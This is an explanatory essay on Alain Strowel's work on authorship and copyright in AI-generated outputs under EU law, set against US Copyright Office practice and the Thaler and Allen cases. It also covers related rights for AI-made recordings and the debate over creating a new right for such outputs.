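# Alain Strowel on authorship and copyright in AI-generated outputs

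## Alain Strowel's writings on AI and the EU test of originality

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right, for a limited time, to decide who may copy their texts, pictures, films and music and make them public. Generative AI systems produce the same kinds of content on request, after training on very large collections of existing works. This raises the questions of when a system's output has a human author, whether any other right covers output that has none, and when output infringes the works in the training data. Alain Strowel, a Belgian professor and lawyer, has dealt with these questions under European Union law, most fully in a study that he and his co-authors finished ten months before ChatGPT appeared.

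Strowel teaches at UCLouvain and at Saint-Louis University in Brussels, and has practised at the Brussels bar since 1988. His IPdigIT profile lists degrees in law, economics and philosophy and a 1992 doctorate in law, drafted at the Max Planck Institute in Munich. Since 2020 he has been a partner at Pierstone, a law firm for the data economy. The doctorate became *Droit d'auteur et copyright* (1993), a 722-page comparison of the continental author's right with Anglo-American copyright. In their *Préface* to a later collection of his essays, Cabay and Ginsburg (2022) summarise the book as arguing that the supposed opposition between the two systems is often a caricature, and that a serious comparison has to show their similarities as well as their differences. In the later essays, Strowel nonetheless holds that copyright mostly attaches to the work as a commercial good and author's right to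 the person of the creator. He locates the differences in the rules on first ownership, on authors' contracts and on moral rights, which let authors insist on being named and on keeping the work intact.

His work on AI appears in four texts. The longest is the European Commission's *Study on copyright and new technologies* (2022), hereafter the 2022 study. The Commission ordered it in October 2020 from a consortium of consultancies, universities and a law firm, and takes no responsibility for the views in it. The first part is about metadata, the information that identifies a work and its rightholders. The second part, on AI in the visual arts, music, film and games, covers whether developers may train on protected works and whether copyright or a related right protects the output. (Related rights are exclusive rights, separate from copyright, that performers, record and film producers, broadcasters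 and press publishers hold.) The team used legal sources, interviews, examples of tools in use and a multi-round survey of legal experts and people in the creative industries.

Strowel most likely wrote the legal analysis in the *Study on copyright and new technologies* jointly with Sari Depreeuw of the law firm Crowell & Moring and Luc Desaunettes-Barbero of UCLouvain. In a notice with the same title, Technopolis Group (2022) credits the first part of the study to the consultant Philippe Rixhon, with support from others, and the second to these three and María del Carmen Calatrava Moreno of Technopolis. The notice does not list who wrote which chapters, but Technopolis ran the survey, and UCLouvain's announcement of *AI technologies in the field of creative industries*, a seminar on the same subject, named Strowel, Depreeuw and Desaunettes-Barbero as the speakers. UCLouvain's repository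 lists all 355 pages, including those on metadata, under Strowel's name with an "et al.", so a reader who sees the study cited as "Strowel 2022" can easily mistake a joint text for his own.

The authors completed the manuscript in January 2022. They discussed AIVA, which composes music; Generated Photos, which supplies pictures of invented faces; and AI Dungeon, a text game. They were not writing about general-purpose chatbots, so their account of how people use AI is more dated than their legal principles.

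The other three texts are later, and Strowel wrote two of them alone. In *ChatGPT and Generative AI Tools* (2023), a four-page editorial for the *International Review of Intellectual Property and Competition Law* (IIC), Strowel reviewed the disputes over scraping the web for training data. In March 2025 he and François Wéry, an intellectual property lawyer and patent adviser who trained as a physicist, published *L'intelligence artificielle pour les juristes*, a book on AI for lawyers. The Brussels bar mentions the book in its course notice, *L'IA pour les juristes* (Barreau de Bruxelles, 2025), and Strowel has since cited the book for figures on investment in AI companies. In *The risks of AI slop and AI model collapse* (2025), an article in the journal *Pin Code*, Strowel argued for paying the human creators on whose work AI models depend.

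In a footnote to the *Pin Code* article, Strowel speaks of "the human dimension of copyright" and adds that the continental tradition protects only original works by individual authors, as opposed to corporate ones. This is his own view of who can be an author, although he is contrasting individuals with companies, not with machines. In another footnote, he discloses that he and Rixhon founded Valunode, an Estonian company building a marketplace for rights data, and that he is its legal counsel. The article recommends better infrastructure for such data.

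The European Copyright Society's 2025 opinion on generative AI does not belong on the list of Strowel's writings. He is active in the society, a group of scholars, but CREATe, the Glasgow research centre that published the opinion as a working paper, names six drafters and he is not among them.

### Expression and ideas

No EU directive gives a general definition of a work, but the Court of Justice of the EU, which interprets EU law for national courts, has given one in its judgments. It requires original subject matter and an expression of it. In *Levola Hengelo* (2018), the Court held that the expression must allow others to identify the subject matter "with sufficient precision and objectivity". Copyright covers only the expression, and everyone remains free to use ideas, theories, methods and systems.

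The 2022 study illustrates the line between ideas and protected expression with Belgian cases on television. In 2008 the Brussels court of appeal protected the format of a show. In 2013 it refused to protect an idea for shows because no written document described their format. Artistic style counts as an idea, and Belgium's supreme court confirmed in 2017 that styles, fashions and genres are free for anyone to use. According to the study, describing a style usually requires looking at several works by an artist or a whole school, and the result is more abstract than anything copyright protects in a single work. An AI model that imitates an artist's style therefore raises a different legal issue from one that reproduces a painting.

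### Originality, case by case

Originality is the harder condition, and most of the law on AI outputs depends on it. A work is original if it is "its author's own intellectual creation". EU lawmakers wrote this test into the directives on computer programs, databases and photographs, and the Court extended it to all kinds of works in *Infopaq* (2009). The 2022 study interprets the phrase as requiring a human contribution, on the policy ground that copyright exists to encourage human creativity, not the production of cultural goods as such. None of the judgments it relies on concerned a work made by a machine, so the step from "author" to "human author" is the study's interpretation of the case law, though the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition reached the same result in 2021.

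*Infopaq* concerned very short texts. A Danish media-monitoring firm scanned newspaper articles, searched them for its clients' keywords, and kept each keyword with the five words before it and the five after. The Court held that single words are not an author's intellectual creation, but that an author can create something through "the choice, sequence and combination" of words, and that eleven words may be enough. It left the national court to decide whether these extracts qualified. The study finds the same three operations (choosing, arranging and combining) in other material, including the text of a software manual.

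*Painer* (2011) concerned a portrait photograph. The Court described the choices a photographer can make at each stage of her work. Before the shot, she chooses the background, the pose and the lighting. While taking it, she chooses the framing, the angle and the atmosphere. Afterwards, she picks a developing technique or uses computer software. Through these choices she can give the picture a "personal touch", even when she aims to render a face faithfully. Under this reasoning, a photographer can use a camera to record the image and software to finish it and still be the author, so long as the choices are hers.

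Effort without such choices does not make a work original. In *Football Dataco* (2012), a case about football fixture lists, the claimants had put considerable labour and skill into a database. The Court held that this does not make a database original where technical considerations, rules or constraints "leave no room for creative freedom". Likewise, spending days on a picture with an image generator does not by itself prove that the picture is original.

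Two later cases dealt with useful objects. *Cofemel* (2019), on clothing designs, confirmed that it is necessary and sufficient for the object to reflect its author's personality through free and creative choices. National courts may not also require artistic merit. *Brompton* (2020), on a folding bicycle, softened the rule on technical constraints. A shape may serve a technical result and still be a work if the technical demands did not stop the designer from expressing their personality in it. Where function allows only one or two possible forms, idea and expression cannot be separated and the shape is not protected. The Court had already said this in 2010 about the graphic interface of computer programs.

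According to the study, a claimant can often prove freedom only in the negative, by showing that no constraint had eliminated choice. Strowel had taken a similar line before he wrote about AI. *L'impact d'Internet sur la protection du droit d'auteur*, a set of lecture slides by Cabay and Strowel, calls the *Football Dataco* formula a "définition en creux", a definition by what is missing. This definition has an obvious weakness, because a designer may be free to paint a table any of forty shades of grey and still leave nothing of her personality in it.

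The Court closed that gap on 4 December 2025 in *Mio/konektra* (joined cases C-580/23 and C-795/23). A Swedish maker of dining tables and the Swiss maker of the USM Haller shelving system had sued retailers over lookalikes, and the Swedish and German courts asked when furniture is a work. Furniture is subject to the same test as everything else, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025). This repeats *Cofemel*, but the judgment goes further on free choices. A choice that no constraint dictated counts only if it bears the imprint of the author's personality and so gives the object a unique appearance. A court may not presume that free choices were creative, and must "seek out and identify" the creative choices in the shape of the object, according to the headnotes in IPPT's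 *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025).

The *Mio/konektra* judgment came almost four years after the 2022 study. It leaves the study's list of ingredients intact but partly undermines its negative method of proof, because an absence of constraints now shows only that creativity was possible, and the claimant must also identify it. Cabay and Strowel trace how Belgium's supreme court required the mark of a personality from 1989, dropped the requirement in January 2012 and had restored it by October 2013. After *Mio/konektra*, a national court seems unlikely to drop it again.

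The judgment is less helpful on evidence. Judges may consider the creative process and the author's intentions only so far as these show in the object, and may not base the decision on them. Wolters Kluwer's *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art?* supports this approach for furniture but finds it awkward for AI, because a few instructions to a system can produce something that looks thoroughly original. It would require claimants who used AI to reveal more about how they worked. Two further references on originality, *Gândul Media Network* and *Institutul G. Călinescu*, were pending when the comment appeared.

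### The same test decides infringement

*Infopaq* was a dispute about copying. The Court had to decide whether a firm that takes eleven words from a newspaper article has reproduced it "in part", which the reproduction right forbids without consent. Whether the articles were works was not at issue. The Court answered with the originality test, which protects a part of a work if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. Copying such a part without consent infringes, however long the article is, but anyone may take eleven commonplace words.

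A low threshold of originality lets a writer claim a single well-made sentence, but it also exposes that writer to liability for taking a single sentence from someone else. Cabay and Strowel discuss a Belgian case about twelve notes of music that shows both effects. The opening of the song "Nuit d'été à Yxos" matched an earlier, well-known song by Salvatore Adamo. In 2000 the Brussels court of appeal held that the later composer could not plausibly deny knowing Adamo's song, and so could not claim originality for the passage. The same facts support an infringement claim under a 2009 ruling of the Belgian supreme court. Under that ruling, once the original elements of two works are similar enough, the later author has to make it plausible that he did not know the earlier work and could not reasonably have known it. Cabay and Strowel feared that the internet would increase both risks, since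 it gives almost every author access to almost every earlier work.

*Mio/konektra* keeps the link between protection and infringement but adds that the defendant must have reproduced creative elements of the work "in a recognisable manner", though even a relatively minor part can suffice. A similar overall impression is not enough, since that is the test for registered designs, and the older work's degree of originality makes no difference. The Wolters Kluwer commentator objects to the recognisability requirement. The Court took it from *Pelham*, a case about sampling a sound recording, where the right protects a producer's investment and originality plays no role. The Court also did not specify whether a specialist or any listener must recognise the element.

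Strowel's own proposal for narrowing the reproduction right predates the current AI debate. Cabay and Ginsburg report that he would confine the right to uses of "the work as a work", with automated text and data mining as his main example of a use that falls outside it. He borrows the idea from fair use, the American defence for certain unlicensed uses, but would apply it when deciding whether there is an infringement at all, whereas American judges apply it when considering a defence. The 2022 study makes a similar suggestion, that the right "might indeed be resized" to permit uses whose output shows no protected element of the input. Strowel had earlier used the French word for "resize", "redimensionner", when proposing to exclude purely technical copies from the right. This doesn't prove that he drafted the study's sentence, but it is a fair guess that the idea came from him.

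## When prompting, selecting or editing makes someone the author of an AI output

In the European Commission's 2022 study, Strowel and his co-authors apply the originality test to AI outputs. Copyright requires originality, which requires free and creative choices, and only humans make such choices. An output that no human shaped in this way therefore has no copyright, however accomplished it is, and the person who ran the system cannot stop others from copying it.

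The premise that an author must be human rests on more than the Court's judgments. The study cites the EU directives on computer programs and databases, which define the author as one or more natural persons, although national law may let a company be the author instead. Hugenholtz and Quintais, in *Copyright and Artificial Creation* (2021), add that Advocate General Trstenjak, advising the Court in *Painer*, the portrait case, concluded that copyright protects only human creations, including those made with a technical aid such as a camera. Belgian law is more explicit. Cabay's report on it, *L'IA et le droit d'auteur* (2025), notes that copyright belongs first to the natural person who created the work, and that no Belgian rule lets a non-human hold it.

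The study separates AI-assisted outputs, which a human author makes using AI as a tool, from AI-generated outputs, which involve no human creative choices at either the input or the output stage. It treats the cases in between as a sliding scale and leaves the courts to decide in each one whether a person has contributed enough to be an author.

Of the 57 people they surveyed, 43 already knew that an output without human creative choices has no copyright, but three of the 57 thought that such outputs don't exist in practice, because somebody always supplies the data, writes the software or operates it. Hugenholtz and Quintais accept that a human is always involved but deny that this is enough. In their test, an output must belong to the literary, scientific or artistic domain, result from human intellectual effort, reflect creative choices and express those choices. Someone who presses a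 "generate" button has arguably made an effort but has made no creative choices.

### "Hello World" and AIVA

The 2022 study's clearest example of an AI-assisted output is "Hello World", an album that the singer Stromae and other invited artists made with the composing program Flow Machines and released in January 2018. A user of Flow Machines first loads music files to set the style. The program then proposes melodies and rhythms, and the user requests changes until satisfied with the result. According to the study, the artists made free and creative choices when they selected music for the dataset, picked and changed the program's proposals, and added vocals, instruments and arrangements. The study concluded that there was "no doubt" that copyright could cover the result.

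The study places music that AIVA composes autonomously at the other end of the scale. A user can choose a style, set the pace, the duration and the number of pieces, and download the result. These settings resemble an order placed with a composer, and the study finds no copyright in the music. But users can also upload their own compositions for the program to imitate, or open a piece in an editor and change the instruments, the tempo and the key. The same program can therefore produce AI-generated music for one customer and AI-assisted music for another, so readers can't tell much about the copyright in a particular piece from a label on the software.

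Choices about training data count towards authorship for "Hello World" but seem to count for less at Generated Photos, which supplies invented faces. According to the study, the company's photographers made creative choices when they took the training pictures, but there was little room for creativity after that, since the company was building a stock of almost 2.7 million faces for customers to use as they liked. A plausible reason is that the musicians chose their data with particular songs in mind, whereas the photographers could not have had any one of those faces in mind.

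### Picking one output from many

The hard case in the study is a person who only picks among finished outputs. An artist may choose with skill and for artistic reasons, but the authors call this a "curatorial effort" of a kind that copyright has traditionally not treated as a work. They also consider whether choosing between several pieces by an AI composer could be enough, and find the effort evident but the originality of the output "less certain". They do not turn this doubt into a rule.

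Generated Photos shows why it is reasonable to doubt that selecting an AI output makes someone its author. In the study, a search of the catalogue for a joyful, front-facing woman with brown hair and blue eyes returned 8,159 faces. Picking the best one may take a good eye, but the person who picks it has not chosen, arranged or combined anything within the picture. The Court looked for originality in those operations in *Infopaq*.

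Hugenholtz and Quintais are more open to the idea that selection can make someone an author. They compare it with the ready-mades of Marcel Duchamp, who exhibited a factory-made urinal as art. They also cite the Swiss scholar Max Kummer, who held that presenting a found object as a work was itself the creative act, though they concede that his theory remains controversial. In a later essay, *Copyright and the Expression Engine* (2024), Hugenholtz proposes a compromise under which someone who selects from a handful of drafts gets "thin" copyright, which protects against reproduction of the image and little more.

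Under *Mio/konektra*, creative choices must show in the object itself, which makes even thin protection harder to defend. A selected image is the same file whether a user chose it from twenty or the system produced only that one. But when a user selects a series of images, their order and combination are visible in the series.

### From a single prompt to hundreds

When Strowel and his co-authors wrote the study, text prompts were not yet the usual way to generate images. The closest they come to discussing prompts is a remark that an engineer might select the training data while the artist describes the desired result. They do not say whether that description makes the artist an author. The discussion of prompts below is an inference from the study's principles and should not be attributed to Strowel.

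On those principles, a prompt counts toward authorship of an image to the extent that the image expresses creative choices made in the prompt. A short prompt usually names a subject and a style, which are ideas that anyone may use. A long, inventive prompt may itself be a literary work, but copyright in the text does not automatically extend to the image.

A Czech court reached a similar result in October 2023. Hugenholtz reports that a law firm brought a test case in Prague over an image of two parties signing a contract. The prompt asked for a formal setting, such as a conference room or a law office in Prague, with only the hands visible. The municipal court found insufficient evidence of human authorship and held that the prompt was at best an unprotected idea. The ruling offers little legal support for conclusions about anything beyond a simple prompt. When Hugenholtz completed his essay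 in 2024, he knew of no other ruling on the issue from a national court in the EU.

Hugenholtz agrees with the Prague court about simple prompts but thinks that longer exchanges often produce a work. He divides the making of an output into three phases. In conception, the user makes choices such as subject, plot, style and format. In execution, the system turns these choices into drafts. In redaction, the user selects, rewrites, crops or recolours. The machine has taken over most of the execution, but a user who studies a draft and writes a new prompt in response returns to conception with a specific change to make. Hugenholtz argues that over many rounds, the gap between what the user asked for and what the image shows gradually disappears. The 2022 study endorses the same three-phase analysis in a footnote, but it cites an earlier report to the Commission that Hugenholtz co-wrote, so it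 does not provide independent support.

He answers the objection that prompts are only ideas by arguing that expression has never been limited to the surface of a work. Copyright in a novel covers a sufficiently detailed storyline as well as the sentences. The nineteenth-century German jurist Josef Kohler called the interwoven ideas beneath the words the "inner form", and Hugenholtz suggests that a series of prompts can create it. Because the machine still produces the surface, he would keep the protection narrow. A short sequence of prompts might give protection only against identical or very similar images, while more intricate work would get close to the usual scope.

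This is persuasive for a user who keeps directing particular features of the image, but much less so for one who reruns nearly the same prompt until they like the result, because that user is selecting, however long it takes. In 2021 Hugenholtz and Quintais could still argue that the creative process mattered more than what was objectively discernible in the output. After *Mio/konektra*, a claimant with hundreds of prompts would need to point to the parts of the picture that embody the choices made in those prompts.

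### Cabay's stricter test

Julien Cabay, who wrote the lecture slides on originality with Strowel, would refuse protection in many cases where Hugenholtz grants it. In *Going Deep* (2024), he agrees with the 2022 study that AI-assisted and AI-generated outputs lie on a continuum, but objects to looking only for the human choices. He argues that a generative model, unlike a camera, does something comparable to choosing between possibilities when it applies its statistical rules. He would therefore ask whether the system could equally have made the person's choices. If it could, the result is not the author's own intellectual creation.

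His reason is competition. He reads the Court's rule in *Brompton* on inseparable idea and expression as a version of the American merger doctrine, which leaves an expression unprotected when there are only a few ways to express the idea. In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), a US appeals court feared that a party could copyright a handful of forms and so exhaust all future uses of the underlying subject. A handful is few for a human author, but a generative model can easily explore thousands or millions of variations, so Cabay infers that far more choices must be available before any of them counts as creative. Otherwise one company could let a model run, claim everything it produced and leave nothing for its competitors.

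But an idea merges with its expression only when there are few ways to express it. A model that can draw a knight on a bridge in a million ways is therefore evidence against merger. Copyright also forbids copying but allows independent creation, so the company's images would restrict only people who had copied them. Cabay could respond by pointing to the burden that Belgian law puts on the later author of a similar work. That burden would worry artists if a company published millions of images, though an artist could credibly reply that nobody knows millions of images.

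Cabay's test would also protect less as models improve, because a machine could have made more of the same choices. He seems prepared to accept much of this loss, since he concludes that copyright is probably unsuited to AI-assisted outputs as such. He presents the argument as new, and no judgment he cites applies the merger doctrine to AI. His argument goes well beyond the 2022 study, which accepted "Hello World" without examining whether Flow Machines could have made the same choices.

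### The US Copyright Office and control

In its January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability*, the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output. Prompts convey ideas, and the system determines how they are expressed. The same prompt can produce many different images, which the Office took as a sign that the user does not control the expression. In the Office's view, revising a prompt many times does not help, because each attempt produces another output without giving the user more control. Adopting the result one likes best does not make the user an author either. The Office did not rule out that future systems might give users enough control.

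The reasoning goes back to the Office's 2023 guidance, which Hugenholtz quotes and criticises. The guidance compares a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style can expect a poem on that subject, but the system determines the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line. Hugenholtz answers that photographers also leave much of the picture to a machine, and nobody asks them to give up the features their cameras produced. The comparison with photography is only partly convincing, because a photographer who repeats a shot with the same scene, light and settings gets nearly the same picture, while repeating a prompt often produces a noticeably different output.

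Under the 2025 report, copyright can protect three kinds of human contribution. A person who feeds in their own drawing keeps copyright in the parts that remain perceptible in the output. A person can also have copyright in a creative selection or arrangement of AI material, and in later creative changes to that material. In each case, copyright covers only the human contribution.

US and EU law therefore treat simple prompts and substantial editing similarly, but they differ on unpredictability. The Copyright Office counts it against authorship when the user could not foresee the output. Hugenholtz and Quintais think EU law requires only a general conception of the work and allows for accidents, such as paint drips on a canvas. The Office also separates human from machine material element by element, while the 2022 study assessed "Hello World" as a whole. A European court could thus recognise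 an image as a work even if the Office would register only parts of it.

Two lawsuits have tested the American position. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Stephen Thaler tried to register an image, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", and named his "Creativity Machine" as its sole author. According to Reed Smith's *DOJ files SCOTUS brief opposing Thaler's bid*, the Copyright Office refused because the application identified no human author, and a district court and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The appeals court's ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it. Because Thaler said a machine made the image autonomously, the case concerns an AI-generated output in the study's sense and does not decide whether prompting can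 make someone an author.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises the question of whether prompting can make someone the author of an AI output. Jason Allen made "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" with the image generator Midjourney, using more than 600 prompts according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, and won a prize with it at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The US Copyright Office refused to register the work after he declined to exclude the Midjourney elements from his claim, as The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* recounts. Allen sued in the federal court in Colorado.

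Allen accuses the Office of a double standard because photographers get copyright even when chance affects their pictures. The government replies that his prompts were ideas and that Midjourney made the expressive choices. It also says he could have registered his own Photoshop work if he had given up his claim to the rest, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*. Both sides have asked the judge to decide without a trial. The case was still pending on 7 July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared. A win for Allen would bring American law closer to Hugenholtz's position, but people could still claim copyright in what they add by hand if he lost.

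### One comic panel under both systems

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a picture of a lighthouse keeper on a stormy night and receives twenty variants. The user picks one, repaints the keeper's face and coat by hand, and uses the picture as the third panel of a comic page with original dialogue.

The prompt alone does not secure copyright in either system. It names a subject and a mood, and is no more specific than the prompt in the Prague case. Choosing one of twenty variants does not change this under the US report. In the EU, the doubt raised in the 2022 study applies to that choice, and Hugenholtz would at most protect the picture against more or less exact copying.

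If the user repaints the face and coat in a way that shows creative choices, the user has copyright in those parts in both the United States and the EU. In the United States, protection covers only those parts, so anyone may copy the lighthouse and the sky. In the EU, protection could extend further. Hugenholtz and Quintais cite a French ruling of 2002 on a map of the Père-Lachaise cemetery, in which choices of colour, contrast and brightness were enough to protect maps based on unprotected satellite photographs. By analogy, extensive repainting could make the whole panel an original work, though a new face and coat probably would not. Even if it did, a rival who took only the sky would have copied none of the user's creative elements. Cabay's test might deny protection even to the repainted parts, if the generator could equally have produced that face and coat.

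Some generators let a user repaint part of a picture by marking an area and prompting again for that area alone. The 2025 US report treats this more favourably than ordinary prompting because the user controls where individual elements go, but it says the outcome depends on the facts of each case. The placement of an element is a choice that shows in the image, so it should also count towards authorship under EU law.

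The comic page is the easiest part. Mills reports that the US Copyright Office protected the text and arrangement of "Zarya of the Dawn", a comic with Midjourney images, but refused to protect the individual images. *Infopaq* supports the same result in the EU, since the user chose, ordered and combined the panels and wrote the words. A publisher who reprinted the page would infringe in both systems, but could probably cut out the third panel, paint over the keeper and use what was left.

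## Outputs without a human author: false claims, producers' rights and proposals for a new right

An AI-generated output has no author, so anyone may copy it under copyright law. The person who ran the system may still control the output, either by falsely claiming to have created it or by holding a related right in a recording of it. In the 2022 study, Strowel and his co-authors addressed both possibilities and advised against creating a new exclusive right for such outputs.

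### False claims of authorship

Copyright in the EU arises without registration, so authors have no certificate to show a judge. Under a 2004 directive on enforcement, courts presume that a person whose name appears on a work in the usual manner is its author, unless someone proves otherwise.

Suppose a woman downloads a piece that AIVA composed autonomously, publishes it under her own name and sues a video maker for copying it. The video maker has to prove that she did not compose it, but the piece sounds like other electronic music and only she knows how it was made. Strowel and his co-authors thought this would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to prove. Some users would pay for a licence they do not need. Collecting societies, which gather royalties and divide them among authors, could also pay false authors money due to human composers.

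The team would keep the presumption that the person named on a piece is its author, because without it every human author would have to prove authorship before suing. But the team would narrow the presumption so that the claimant would still have to show that the piece is a work. In the multi-round (Delphi) survey, 33 of 52 respondents wanted to leave the presumption unchanged. The team also polled a small group of scholars it calls "ECS experts", who cast 9 of their 13 votes for the narrower reading. ECS most likely stands for the European Copyright Society, in which Strowel is active, so these votes are weak evidence of support outside his own circle.

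The narrower reading puts the burden on the right person, but that burden may be easy to meet. Under *Mio/konektra*, judges look for creative choices in the object itself, so someone falsely claiming authorship might succeed just by describing the picture. The study considered penalties for deceptive claims as a last resort, and noted that collecting societies could already use the penalty clauses in their statutes.

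In the United States, applicants registering a work have to list AI-generated elements in a field called "Material Excluded", according to Wolters Kluwer's *Originality in the Age of AI*, and the US Copyright Office has registered hundreds of works involving AI material. The procedure depends heavily on applicants' honesty, because the Office's examiners see only the finished image.

Communia, an association that defends the public domain, wants registration in Europe too. Its *Policy paper #22 against new exclusive rights for AI-generated outputs* proposes full copyright only for works that their authors register, whether or not they used AI. Unregistered works would get only moral rights. Users could then look up whether anyone had a commercial interest in an output. But the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids states from making copyright depend on formalities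 such as registration, at least for foreign works.

### Exclusive rights in a track that nobody composed

Record producers have a related right in their recordings, which lawyers call phonograms. International treaties define a phonogram as a fixation of the sounds of a performance "or other sounds". A fixation is any embodiment of sounds from which a device can play or copy them.

A track from AIVA can meet this definition even though it has no copyright. The program composes the music, renders it and produces the audio file in one process. Saving the file fixes the sounds, and the definition does not require anybody to have written the music, played it or spent money on recording it. Strowel and his co-authors therefore concluded that saving the track to a hard disk might be enough. Whoever counts as the producer could then forbid others to copy the recording, distribute it or put it online.

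The producer's right covers the recording and not the melody, so a rival could record a new performance of the same tune. This matters little for background music, because customers usually want the finished file. *Pelham*, the sampling case, also limits the right. An artist who uses a sample in a new work does not reproduce the recording if the sample is changed so that listeners cannot recognise it.

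The study is cautious about whether machine-made tracks qualify, and Communia likewise writes that users "could potentially" benefit. Wolters Kluwer states flatly that the right protects AI-generated music. None of the three cites a court judgment on the point.

It is also unclear who the producer would be. The treaties give the right to whoever takes the initiative and responsibility for fixing the sounds. The user starts the process by pressing a button, but can do so only because the provider built the system. The study leaves the question open. The user seems the better candidate, since the provider does not decide that a particular track should exist. However, the provider's terms of use may assign the right to someone else.

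This odd result goes back to the Rome Convention of 1961. Making a record then took a studio, equipment and technicians, so nobody needed to make investment part of the definition. EU directives still justify the right by investments that are "especially high and risky", even though a phone now records well enough for online release.

A musician who performs the AIVA track may have less protection than the person who saved it. The treaties describe performers as people who perform "literary or artistic works" or, in a later treaty, folklore, and the Court of Justice adopted that description in *RAAP* (2020). A pianist who plays Mozart has a performer's right because Mozart's sonatas are works, even though nobody holds copyright in them today. If no human composed the piece, it is not a work, and the pianist may have no right in her playing. Some survey respondents argued that she should have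 one, by analogy with folklore and old music. The study questions whether the wording of every national law allows this, and proposes an EU definition of performance that would cover cultural performances regardless of who or what composed the piece, but exclude sport. All ten votes in the scholars' poll favoured separating the performer's right from copyright in the piece.

Protection for other outputs depends on the medium and, for still pictures, on the country. Film producers have a right in moving images on much the same terms as record producers, and a press publisher's right can cover an automated news report within a publication. No related right covers a machine-written novel. Germany gives photographs that fail the originality test 50 years of protection after publication, and Spain gives "mere photographs" 25 years. Strowel and his co-authors thought that photograph-like outputs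 might qualify. They objected less to this than to the producers' rights, because these countries had deliberately chosen to protect pictures made without creative choices. It is still doubtful whether a picture made without a camera counts as a photograph. Italy's similar rule refers to "photographic or analogous processes", which an image generator does not obviously use.

The study recommends requiring producers to show an actual investment in the recording. A monthly subscription to an AI service would not count. The scholars gave this idea 6 of 10 votes, but among the survey's 50 respondents on related rights, 20 opposed it and 12 supported it. One respondent objected that nobody could set a fair threshold because creators' resources differ so much. A singer who records at home on a laptop may spend no more than an AIVA subscriber, and she would lose the producer's right too. The loss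 seems tolerable because she would keep her copyright in the song and her right as a performer.

### Whether AI-generated outputs need a right of their own

Strowel and his co-authors argued against a new right because a machine, unlike a human author, needs no encouragement to create, and because they found no market failure. Outputs are easy to copy, which would normally discourage investors, but AI companies can earn money by charging for access to their systems instead of controlling the outputs. Companies such as AIVA and Generated Photos had invested and found customers without waiting for legal protection.

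The survey supports this conclusion less clearly than the interviews do. Respondents rated each option separately, and 27 of 57 agreed at least somewhat with a new right alongside copyright, 21 with leaving the outputs unprotected and 18 with extending copyright to them. The scholars were more sceptical, with 7 of their 12 votes for no protection, 3 for a new right based on investment and 1 for copyright. The team also asked who should own any new right. Of 28 respondents, 7 chose the user, 6 the producer of the AI system, 3 its developers and 1 the system itself, while 11 gave other answers.

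The best argument for a new right is that it would give users an incentive to produce and publish AI outputs. In *Robot Creativity*, Senftleben and Buijtelaar (2020) use incentive theory to decide whether AI creations deserve protection, how far that protection should extend and who should own it. According to the 2022 study's summary, they argue that the programmer can already rely on patents and on copyright in the software, while the user may have no right in the result. A neighbouring right (also called a related right) would give the user that incentive. They also consider the benefit of leaving outputs in the public domain, and who is liable when an AI creation infringes somebody else's rights.

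Strowel and his co-authors replied that users already had other reasons to use AI. A game studio saves labour, and someone posting a skateboarding video gets free music from the platform. These users would acquire rights they never intended to enforce, and everyone else would still need permission. The reply is convincing for casual users but weaker for a business that spends heavily on selecting and publishing outputs. Such a business may, however, get copyright through its choices.

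Since 1988, Britain has had a rule for computer-generated works without a human author. Section 9(3) of its copyright act treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for such a work as its author. The protection is shorter than usual and includes no moral rights. Ireland has a similar rule. Blaszczyk (2023), in *Contradictions of Computer-Generated Works' Protection*, calls the British rule self-contradictory, because the same act protects only original works and originality requires an author. He found a single case that cited the rule. The 2022 study reports the same criticism and adds that scholars consider both countries' rules incompatible with EU law.

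The UK has the longest experience of such a rule. After an earlier consultation, its government kept the rule because it saw no evidence that the protection did harm. In March 2026, the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* instead proposed removing the protection in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value, while keeping copyright for works made with AI assistance. In the consultation that preceded the report, most people who answered the question about the protection had supported removing it. The report does not itself change the law, and the government also proposes to keep monitoring how people use the protection.

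Communia opposes a new right on grounds close to the study's. It argues that lawmakers should take material out of the public domain only on clear economic evidence, and that the AI market is thriving without a new right. It also fears that the volume of AI outputs is already crowding out human creators on some platforms. A more practical objection is that, even with a new right, users would still have to find out whether an output has a human author, because they would need to know whether copyright applied as well. Communia notes that the US Copyright Office also opposed a new right in its 2025 report, along with an extension of copyright.

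### Labelling

If creators had to disclose their use of AI, false claims of authorship would be easier to expose. In the survey, 39 respondents (68%) supported a legal duty to inform customers about outputs made without human creative decisions, and 34 (60%) supported one for works made with the aid of AI. The scholars preferred to deal with the matter outside copyright law, such as in consumer law (6 of 12 votes).

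Strowel and his co-authors also rejected a disclosure duty within copyright law. The Berne Convention bans formalities, so protection could not depend on disclosure. Artists have never had to reveal their techniques, and some treat the story of how a work came about as part of the work. The team also saw no clear way to set the duty's scope. If it covered only AI-generated outputs, someone would have to decide which outputs those are, while if it covered every AI tool, so many works would carry a notice that people would learn little from it. They suggested that lawmakers could consider a disclosure duty in other legislation, and mentioned the draft AI regulation.

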